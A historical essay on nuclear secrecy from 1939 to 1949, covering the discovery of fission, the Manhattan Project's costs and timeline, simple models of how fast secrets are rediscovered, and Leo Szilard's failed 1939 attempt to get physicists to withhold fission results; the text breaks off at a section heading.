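# Nuclear secrecy in the early Cold War: would hiding fission have made catastrophe less likely?

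## Fission, the bomb and the American monopoly, 1938–1949

Nuclear secrecy is the deliberate withholding of knowledge about how to release energy from the atomic nucleus, especially in a bomb. It began in 1939, when a few physicists tried to keep their results out of the journals, and the United States wrote it into law in 1946. Between those dates, the American government built the first atomic bombs in secret and dropped two of them on Japan. No other country had one until 1949. It is hard to say whether more or less secrecy would have made a catastrophic war less likely, because secrecy affected the danger in several ways. It could slow a rival down. It could also prolong the period in which only one side had the bomb, and it left each government guessing at what the other had and what it meant to do.

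### How a chain reaction works

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element the atom is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. Uranium has 92 protons. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, with 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, with 143, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a short official history from the US Department of Energy.

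Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element, among the products, because the uranium nucleus had split in two. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had fled the Nazis to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the split released, and Frisch named the process fission. The products weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass is released as energy, in line with Einstein's formula *E = mc²*.

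One splitting uranium nucleus releases very little energy, but it also throws off neutrons, usually two, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a working reactor. If it is above 1, the reaction grows, and after *n* steps a single fission has become *kⁿ*. With *k* = 2, about eighty steps would split all of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235.

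In practice, some neutrons escape through the surface and others are absorbed by atoms that do not split. A small lump loses too many neutrons to keep the reaction going, so the lump must exceed a certain size, called the critical mass. In 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about ten kilograms. That November, an American committee gave only a range, from two to a hundred kilograms.

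Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235. A moderator is a material that slows neutrons down, such as graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen). With a good moderator and a sensible arrangement of the fuel, a reactor can run on natural uranium. A graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes of uranium, and a heavy-water reactor only one or two (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

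Unlike a reactor, a bomb has to work with fast neutrons. A reaction that depends on slow neutrons takes too long, and the heat pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. A fast-neutron reaction requires concentrated fissile material.

### Why the material took most of the effort

A bomb could be made from either of two materials. One, uranium-235, exists in nature, but it is chemically identical to uranium-238, so no chemical process can separate them. Engineers had to use the difference in mass, which is about three parts in 238. One method, gaseous diffusion, repeatedly pushes a uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Another sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. According to Gosling, a single instrument of the kind available in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years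 to collect one gram of uranium-235.

Plutonium, the other material, barely exists in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns by stages into plutonium-239, which fissions even more readily than uranium-235. Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can extract it, but it is harder to use in a weapon. A uranium bomb can be simple, with an explosive charge that fires one piece of uranium down a gun barrel into another. Plutonium from a reactor also contains plutonium-240, which would start the chain reaction too early in a gun. The designers therefore had to crush a ball of plutonium inward with precisely shaped explosives, a method they called implosion.

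Ord's breakdown of the spending shows that 80 per cent went to the two sites that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs. Oak Ridge, the site in Tennessee that separated uranium, took 60 per cent, and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, took 20 per cent. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed both bombs, took 4 per cent, and other research and development took another 4 per cent. The whole programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about 0.75 per cent of one year's American output, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Two-thirds of the money went on building the plants and one-third on running them.

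These shares understate the importance of research. As Ord points out, scientists cost little to hire but were in very short supply, and no country could have found many more good ones during the war. Even so, a government could have read everything in print about fission in 1940 and still have needed years and very expensive factories to build a weapon.

### The dates

The dates up to 1946 in this outline come from Gosling, and the later ones from *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* by Holloway, the historian of the Soviet bomb.

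| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland and the Second World War begins |
| 13 August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, which gives the Manhattan Project its name |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists explode a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, the Trinity test |
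| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft bomb Hiroshima (uranium) and Nagasaki (plutonium) |
| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests a hydrogen device of 10 megatons |
| August 1953 | The Soviet Union tests an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb |
| November 1955 | The Soviet Union tests a full hydrogen bomb |

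The American nuclear monopoly lasted a little over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. The United States was still ahead when it ended. By Holloway's account, the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949, and for a third only at the end of December. But the monopoly did not give the United States a weapon that could win a war alone. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

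A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to set off a second reaction, in which light nuclei join together, and it can be far more powerful than a fission bomb alone. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of 15,000 tons of TNT and killed 70,000 people at once and 140,000 in total by the end of 1945. One device that the Americans tested in the spring of 1954 was about a thousand times stronger. That March, the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that he had heard four or five such bombs would obliterate several million people in London. Three days later, the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said in a speech that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization".

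So how bad a war would be depends heavily on when it happens. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of a war that kills tens of millions of people or more, weighted by how many it would kill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one policy leaves a 10 per cent chance of a war in the late 1940s that kills 30 million people, or 3 million expected deaths. Another policy avoids that war but leaves a 2 per cent chance of one in the 1960s that kills 400 million. The second policy makes war five times less likely, but it is worse by this measure because it leads to 8 million expected deaths. The definition also covers wars in which atomic bombs cause less than half of the deaths. Under the war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, most of Western Europe would be lost and then retaken in a long land campaign like that of 1944–45. Such a war could kill tens of millions with few atomic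 bombs or none.

### Three kinds of hiding

Talk of "the atomic secret" tends to run together three different efforts, by different people, to hide different things.

In 1939 and 1940 physicists themselves tried to keep new scientific results secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, led a campaign for self-censorship, which had no legal force, so that Germany would not learn of the results. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the physicist who wrote the American government's public account of the bomb project, records in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* that the leading French physicist, Frédéric Joliot, refused to join and that publication went on freely for about another year. From the spring of 1940 American journal editors voluntarily sent papers that might be sensitive to a committee of scientists, who advised on whether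 to print them.

Wartime state secrecy, by contrast, concealed an industrial project, including its sites and progress, and the fact that a government thought a bomb feasible. The change began in June 1940, when Vannevar Bush, the head of a new federal research committee, blocked further articles on uranium. Secrecy tightened under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942. *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021) describes a strict policy of compartmentalization, which kept each part of the work closed off from the rest. Truman revealed the most important secret, that a bomb was feasible, when he announced the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

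After the war, the government could no longer hide that a bomb could work, or roughly how. It published Smyth's account on 12 August 1945. Ord explains that Groves had commissioned it partly to establish what scientists could talk about, so that the state could prosecute anyone who gave away the key details it left out. The state now hid designs, production methods and the number of bombs in the stockpile. Congress gave this secrecy a legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. As quoted in Physics World, it covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", along with the production of fissionable material and its use for power. *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), a set of reviews of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on the subject, describes the aim as government ownership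 of the weapons and a monopoly over them.

These efforts at secrecy had different effects, so a conclusion about one does not apply to the others. If every physicist had kept quiet about fission in 1939, that would have slowed the American project as well as the German one. Hiding the size of the stockpile in 1948 did not slow anyone's research, but it left Soviet leaders unsure how large a threat they faced.

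### Preventive and pre-emptive war

A government starts a preventive war when it expects its enemy to be stronger later and would rather fight now. It starts a pre-emptive war when it believes the enemy is about to attack and tries to strike first. A government planning a preventive war can choose the date, perhaps years before any danger arrives, but one that expects an imminent attack may have only hours to act.

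An American attack in 1948 to stop the Soviet Union from ever building a bomb would have been preventive, and some Americans called for one. An attack on Soviet airfields in 1955, prompted by reports that crews were loading bombs, would have been pre-emptive. Until August 1949 there was no Soviet atomic strike to pre-empt, so the main nuclear danger during the American monopoly was preventive war. Once both sides had bombs, either kind of war was possible.

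### Two opposed answers

Within six weeks of Hiroshima, American leaders had put two answers to the question about secrecy on record. One was that concealment gains time and keeps the weapon from tyrants, and the other was that it prolongs a dangerous imbalance and creates fear.

In his *Radio Report to the American People on the Potsdam Conference* (1945), broadcast on the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Truman called the bomb "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world". He said the United States, Britain and Canada would therefore keep secret how to make it until there was a way to control it. He was also thinking of Germany, and told listeners it would have been a disaster if the enemy had found the bomb first.

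The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, wrote to Truman on 11 September to urge a direct offer to Moscow. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, predicted that if the Americans and British held the bomb as a bloc against the Soviet Union, the result would be "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He guessed that the Soviet Union would master production in four to twenty years, but thought the exact number mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner by then. He conceded that an early approach might bring Soviet bombs a little sooner. In the broadcast, Truman had treated the extra years without a Soviet bomb as time to find a means of control, whereas Stimson thought distrust would build up in those years and make control harder to achieve.

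Stimson also suspected, correctly, that the race had already started. Holloway dates Stalin's decree for a crash programme to 20 August 1945, three weeks before the memorandum. The decree supports the forecast of a race, but it is weaker evidence that secrecy caused one. It came two weeks after Hiroshima and eleven days after Truman's broadcast, so we cannot tell from its date whether Stalin was reacting to the refusal to share the bomb or to the bomb itself. Holloway stresses the bomb's use on Japan, which Stalin took as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand in the peace.

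## Which parts of the knowledge could be hidden, and for how long

How long a scientific secret lasts depends on how many other people are looking for the answer and how close they are to finding it. For the atomic bomb, this varied a lot from one finding to the next. To get from ordinary physics to a weapon, a country had to learn that uranium splits, that splitting frees neutrons and how many, that a reactor can run, that a bomb of practical size is feasible, how to make the fissile material, and how to build the device.

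*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) lists the main scientific discoveries by whether physicists published them at the time. The table follows that list and takes most of the dates for other countries from Ord.

| Finding | Who had it first | Who else had it | In print at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium splits | Berlin, December 1938 | Paris had one of the products by July 1938, without recognising it | Yes, January 1939 |
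| The split frees neutrons | Paris, early 1939 | Columbia University in New York, by mid-March 1939 | Yes, March 1939 |
| It frees two or more of them | Columbia and Paris, March to April 1939 | | Yes, April 1939 |
| A reactor can work, given a good moderator | American, French, German and Soviet groups, June 1939 to February 1940 | | No |
| Carbon is a good enough moderator | Columbia, spring 1940 | Soviet Union, 1940 | Only from the Soviet side |
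| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940; Britain, early 1941; Soviet Union, 1943, through spies | No |
| A country could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb | Britain, spring 1940 | United States, 1941, from the British | No |

### Why nobody saw fission before 1938

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began bombarding uranium with neutrons in the spring of 1934. They expected uranium, element 92, to absorb a neutron and turn into element 93, which nobody had ever seen. Several new kinds of radioactivity appeared. Fermi checked that one of them did not come from uranium or the elements just below it, and concluded that it came from something heavier. He won the 1938 Nobel Prize partly for this conclusion, but the radioactivity actually came from fragments of split uranium.

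Nobody searched further down the periodic table, because physicists were sure that a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons) out of a nucleus. Pearson (2015) reports in *On the belated discovery of fission* that, under the theory of the day, a uranium nucleus hit by a slow neutron was 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into equal halves as to emit an alpha particle. A slow neutron actually shares its energy with the whole nucleus, which can wobble like a drop of liquid until it breaks, but the theory assumed that the neutron strikes one small cluster of particles and leaves the rest alone. Sime (2015) points out in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission* that chemists also wrongly expected the elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals. Some of the fission fragments did behave that way, so they could be mistaken for those elements.

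In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the uranium might be breaking into several large pieces. Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, recalled in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989) that the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. He thought any of them could easily have found fission in 1935 if they had grasped the article's importance. Noddack did not try the experiment herself.

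Evidence of fission kept turning up before anyone recognised it. The Rome physicists covered a uranium sample with aluminium foil to block its ordinary alpha particles, and the foil also blocked the fission fragments, which would have produced enormous pulses in their detector. Segrè had heard that a group in Zurich did see the pulses and blamed them on faulty equipment. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann reported signs of barium, and Lise Meitner told him to throw the results away. By July 1938 Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch in Paris had found a substance that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, but they could not believe that uranium had turned into something so much lighter.

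These laboratories all missed fission because they shared a wrong assumption, so a few more groups working on uranium would probably have missed it too. But by the summer of 1938, the Paris group had most of what it needed to discover fission. If Otto Hahn and Strassmann had kept their barium result to themselves that December, the secret would probably have lasted months rather than years. They made the discovery in Berlin, so they would also have had to keep it from the German government. Segrè describes both men as strongly anti-Nazi, and Hahn told Meitner about the result before he told his Berlin colleagues, but he published it almost at once.

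### How fast other laboratories repeated it

Several laboratories saw fission within about two weeks, after four years in which nobody had seen it. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), Otto Frisch detected the large pulses from fission in Copenhagen on 13 January 1939, and a Columbia team did so on the 25th. The next day Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr announced the discovery at a conference in Washington. The Carnegie Institution and Johns Hopkins University both confirmed it on the 28th. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* and saw the pulses a day later.

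Laboratories in all these places already had the equipment, and people could learn what to look for from a newspaper story. John Dunning of Columbia wrote in his notebook on 27 January that his group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet", a day after Bohr and Fermi had told the conference about fission. Badash and colleagues conclude that by then there was no chance of suppressing the news.

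It was also easy to guess that fission frees neutrons. The Berkeley theorist Robert Oppenheimer, who had just argued that fission was impossible, suggested it within minutes of seeing the pulses. Measuring the neutrons was harder, because the experimenter had to distinguish a few new ones from the many that had caused the fissions. Weart counts only two groups doing this, in Paris and at Columbia. There may have been a third, since Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to colleagues in February that Alvarez was looking for neutrons too.

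### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose *n* laboratories are working on the same question, and each finds the answer independently at a constant rate of *r* per year. Together they find it at a rate of *nr*, so the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(*nr*) years. With six laboratories and *r* = 0.25, each alone would take four years on average, but the first discovery would take an average of only 1/(6 × 0.25) years, or eight months.

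If *m* of the laboratories agree to publish nothing, only the other *n* − *m* can publish the result, and the expected wait until it appears in print rises to 1/((*n* − *m*)*r*). The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for 1939.

| Laboratories in the pact | Laboratories outside | Expected wait | Gain from the pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 months | none |
| 2 | 4 | 12 months | 4 months |
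| 4 | 2 | 24 months | 16 months |
| 5 | 1 | 48 months | 40 months |

Most of the delay comes from the last laboratories to join the pact. The first two add four months in total, while the fifth alone adds two years. One refusal therefore shortens the delay only slightly when several other laboratories have also refused, but greatly when the pact is nearly complete. These delays are averages, and even with five of the six laboratories in the pact, there is a 22 per cent chance that the remaining one finds the answer within a year.

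The actual rate of discovery per laboratory varied widely. Before December 1938, the Rome laboratory had worked on uranium for a little over a year, and those in Berlin and Paris for roughly three and a half years each. They made one discovery in about eight laboratory-years, so *r* ≈ 0.12. After the news broke, Paris and Columbia each took less than two months to show that fission frees neutrons, a rate of more than six discoveries a year. If every laboratory had been that fast, a single laboratory outside the pact would have ruined the pact by the spring.

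Some laboratories could move faster than others. Paris and Columbia had strong neutron sources and were already interested in chain reactions, while most other laboratories lacked one or the other. An agreement between those two might have kept the knowledge hidden for much longer than the number of laboratories would suggest. The attempt to reach one by letter and telegram in the spring of 1939 failed when the French decided to publish.

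### What each country found alone

From 1940 the war cut the national groups off from each other, so historians can see what each one worked out on its own. Weart's *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* (1977) traces the four-factor formula, an elementary piece of reactor theory that breaks *k*, the number of new fissions per fission, into four quantities. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered the formula independently at least six times.

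Most of them then ignored it. Only the French and Fermi's team in Chicago connected the formula to their experiments, in entirely different ways. So secrecy did little to keep the formula from a rival, but a rival who had it might still lack the understanding needed to use it.

The idea of a plutonium bomb also did not stay an American secret for long. Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, reached the basic idea in May 1940, and Leo Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Weart thinks the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans, but by Ord's dates a German scientist had the same idea in July. The delay therefore kept the idea from Germany for about two months. Soviet physicists did not find the idea themselves and learned it only when spies reported it in 1943, even though two Berkeley physicists had published the first step, the creation of element 93, in June 1940. Soviet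 physicists noticed that article only after the spies had told them why it mattered.

The order of the countries was different for uranium-235. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then both in Britain, realised in the spring of 1940 that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of it. American researchers had been thinking about slow neutrons and had not considered a fast-neutron bomb until the British explained the idea. According to Ord, German scientists seem never to have considered one, while Soviet scientists worked it out for themselves.

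Some Soviet physicists were already pressing for a nuclear weapon before Germany invaded in 1941, but their government did not believe in the idea. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) reports that he and a colleague in Kharkov had applied to the commissariat's inventions office with a scheme for using uranium-235 as an explosive. Maslov had also worked on ways to separate the isotope, and he asked for a special laboratory. Leading scientists in Moscow had strongly criticised the idea, and he did not get his programme.

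Mistakes made in several countries hid some knowledge more effectively than censorship did. Britain and Germany both mismeasured graphite and gave it up as a moderator. Soviet physicists measured it correctly and published the result, but they assumed an inefficient fuel arrangement and concluded that a graphite reactor would need enriched uranium. The American, British and Soviet programmes all tried and dropped centrifuges for separating uranium. Nobody knew in 1943 that fairly minor changes would make them work. Small teams managed it after the war, and Ord puts centrifuges at about 50 times the efficiency of the other methods.

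### What the missing papers gave away

Others can also notice when papers are withheld. By the summer of 1940, American physicists were holding back sensitive work on fission. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, read foreign journals when he could. The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he noticed that the regular articles on uranium had stopped appearing. He concluded that foreign governments had classified the work and were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

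Flerov had a personal reason to notice the silence. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and American physicists ignored the finding. Igor Golovin, the biographer of the Soviet project's leader, Igor Kurchatov, later said this lack of response was one of the things that convinced the Soviets (quoted by JF Ptak Science Books).

Flerov correctly inferred from the gap in the journals that a project probably existed. He could learn nothing from it about plutonium or graphite, and a reader in Moscow could not have designed anything from it. The Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes Stalin's small programme of late 1942 and early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to intelligence reports on the British and American work. Flerov's letters may have helped, but nobody can say how much.

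The Americans could have tried to avoid this by letting well-known scientists go on publishing harmless papers, and the committee that reviewed fission papers did approve some. But a convincing show of normal science would have taken up the time of the people the project most needed, and Ord doubts there was any realistic way around the problem.

### Working from open sources

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who set out in the autumn of 1945 to show that the remaining nuclear secrets were of little value. The five faculty members and four graduate students had worked on radar during the war, and none had joined the Manhattan Project. They read the pre-war journals and the government's Smyth Report, and held a series of seminars on what could be inferred from them. None was an expert on the topic he or she presented.

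Within months, William Stephens and his group had a book manuscript. Its eleventh chapter covered the physics of the bomb and outlined the implosion method, which the Smyth Report had left out and the government kept classified until 1951. An official accused the group of having seen secret reports. Stephens replied that "implosion" was in Webster's dictionary and that a figure on plutonium production had come from Bohr, through the *New York Times*.

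Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, warned that the army could hardly tell the authors exactly which passages to remove without revealing which of their guesses were right, and he advised it to say nothing. But General Groves insisted on cutting the section on bomb design, and the authors agreed. The book came out in late 1948 and attracted almost no attention.

The seminar has two weaknesses as a test of secrecy. First, William Parsons, a naval officer who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, suspected that the group had tried out its guesses in conversation with physicists who had been there and learned from their reactions. Wellerstein reports no proof of this, but nobody had isolated the group, and such conversations would have been easy. Second, the seminar produced only an outline. Turning the same idea into a weapon at Los Alamos had taken some of the best scientists in the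 world and a great deal of experimentation.

Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in California, began a much stricter test in the spring of 1964, described in records published by the National Security Archive (2025). Officials called the next, unknown country to get the bomb the "Nth country", and the laboratory wanted to know what such a country could do without access to secrets. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only open literature. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations. The supervising committee communicated with them only in writing so that facial expressions could not give anything away, the kind of leak Parsons had suspected in Philadelphia.

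The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but the team, working part-time, took about three. In April 1967 they submitted a plutonium implosion design for a hypothetical test. The reviewers told them it would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. The team could have finished a uranium weapon much sooner, but they thought implosion was the better long-term choice and the more interesting problem.

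This is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy about the basic design could delay a capable country by a few years at most. It can't be applied directly to 1945, because the three men had twenty years of new literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, and they built nothing. A typical estimate at the time put the reactor and plants needed to make the plutonium at $60 million, plus $10 million a year and several hundred people to run them. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited their report, doubted that a few sheets of paper could ever convey how to make the bomb, because so much of the skill comes from practice and from working beside people who already have it.

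### What Hiroshima disclosed

One advantage the Livermore team listed over wartime Los Alamos was "knowing that a bomb could be built". Before August 1945 no government outside the American and British alliance could be sure of that, and experts had given discouraging advice. In April 1939 Bohr said that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. That spring even Szilard, who took the danger very seriously, guessed that a bomb would probably be too heavy for an aircraft. When the war began, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought a bomb could not be built.

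Ord compares a government's position in those years to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. A state that spent half of what a bomb required would lose the money and have no bomb, and it did not know how much was enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb is worth five times the cost of the programme and that ministers give it a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected return is half the cost, so they refuse. If they then learn that another country has built a bomb, they may raise their estimate to 80 per cent even though their scientists have learned no new physics. The expected return is now four times the cost, so they approve the programme.

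The attack on Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb worked, that an aircraft could carry it and that a rich country could produce one within a few years. Stalin's spies had already reported much of this, but the attack removed his doubts about their reports, and he expanded his programme within two weeks. The United States could not use the weapon without revealing these facts. It could still keep designs and production methods secret after August 1945, but those were details that a determined state could now pay its own scientists and engineers to work out.

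## The physicists' attempt to withhold their results, 1939–1940

In early 1939 no government was keeping fission research secret, so only the physicists who did the experiments could keep the results out of print. Leo Szilard asked them to do so that spring, but the attempt failed within weeks. He tried again in 1940 with much the same plan, and by the end of the summer a committee of American physicists was withholding every sensitive paper on fission.

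### A secret patent

Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in London in September 1933. He had read *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells's novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In March 1934 he began filing British patent applications. A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law let an inventor assign a weapons patent to the state and ask for secrecy. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that he saw no other way to keep the idea from the public.

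Szilard explained his ideas at the army's research department in Woolwich in September 1935, but the War Office (1935) replied that it saw no reason to keep his patent specification secret. The Admiralty took the patent instead, and it stayed sealed from 1936 to 1949.

The patent did not describe a bomb. Szilard knew of no element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, and his first candidate, beryllium, turned out to be stable. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein suggests that Szilard never expected a patent to stop the Germans and mainly wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research. Szilard also had a longer-term use in mind. He told John Cockcroft, a Cambridge physicist, that scientists might use such patents to gain some influence over "a socially dangerous development" (Cockcroft and Szilard, 1936). He wanted no money from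 the patents, and proposed that men like Ernest Rutherford, Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot decide what to do with them.

In 1935 Szilard also wrote to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that physicists share results in the dangerous area only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that most people would think it too early to act until it was too late. According to Weart, leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to profit from his patents and disliked secrecy in science. By December 1938 he too had given up on the chain reaction and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request.

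### The letter of 2 February 1939

Szilard, now in New York, wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot, the two men most likely to look for neutrons from fission. Fermi had just arrived at Columbia University, and his answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

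On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, which might then lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". Physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publication and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same, but they had not decided. Szilard said he would send a cable if they did, and described his letter as merely a precaution in case that happened.

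The request was weak. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and asked for help for a refugee scientist, but he did not mention secrecy. The French could reasonably conclude that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that they thought the idea had been abandoned: "We simply published." Their note reporting that fission releases neutrons appeared in *Nature* in mid-March.

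Meanwhile Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission at Columbia, and Fermi's group soon found them by a different method. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day.

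A few days later, in Washington, Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's view. He asked the journal to wait. When the three heard about the French note, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would decide whether a chain reaction could work. They left the decision to George Pegram, who ran Columbia's physics department.

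### The telegram of 31 March

Szilard's friends used Pegram's delay to approach the French. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a close friend of Halban's, signed a telegram to Paris. In it he said that the Americans were holding their papers and asked whether Joliot would do the same. Under the proposal, physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, but the journals would delay printing them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would receive the results in manuscript.

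Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and the Hungarian-born physicist Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge. Blackett and Cockcroft promptly agreed to help and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Physicists at Cambridge already had a result of their own to withhold. In a cable of 23 March, kept in the file of Cockcroft and Szilard, Cockcroft told Pegram that his measurements showed more than one neutron released for each neutron absorbed. So before the telegram went out, laboratories in at least three countries had evidence that a chain reaction might be possible.

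Niels Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that physicists could keep anything truly important from military experts. He went along anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing anything, though he apparently did not post it at once. In America the group won over Richard Roberts's team at the Carnegie Institution in Washington and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office, so he could put anyone else who took up the subject in touch with the group.

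### Why Joliot refused

Joliot's team cabled back around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned the week before that Science Service, an American science news agency, had told the press on 24 February about Roberts's work.

Roberts had found delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus release some seconds after fission and which are too few to keep a chain reaction going. The Science Service writer had noted that they might not be enough, but his headline was about an explosive chain reaction. On 16 March the agency made things worse with a release that wrongly described the French discovery as "a confirmation of" Roberts's. Weart thinks it very likely that the French had seen this release, in which case they had read that the Americans had made their discovery first.

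Szilard replied that Roberts's finding was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers or thought that everyone should publish everything. Joliot answered, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now."

Weart collected other reasons that members of the team later recalled. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy for secrecy. The team expected nuclear power long before any bomb, because the only bomb they could imagine needed tons of natural uranium. They were right that no such bomb would be built soon. They also needed money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if others published first. They found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact when its only backers, as far as they knew, were two Central European refugees loosely connected to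 Columbia. Even if every laboratory kept the pact, manuscripts passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

Joliot gave Szilard a shorter list of reasons in a letter of 19 April and said they were his only ones. Laboratories that Szilard had not warned were also working on the question, and the press in France and abroad had clearly explained how much energy was at stake. He supported an agreement in principle but thought it had to cover every laboratory able to do the work. The letter is better evidence than recollections from much later, but Joliot would hardly have told Szilard that he feared for his funding or feared losing a race. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* gives a version close to the first cable. It attributes the refusal to one letter in the *Physical Review*, sent in before all the Americans had joined.

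Pegram gave up soon afterwards, and the Columbia papers went to press. By Szilard's account, Pegram too had wrongly believed that the secret was out. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and took this as proof that they had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber and sworn him to secrecy.

### What the French paper set off

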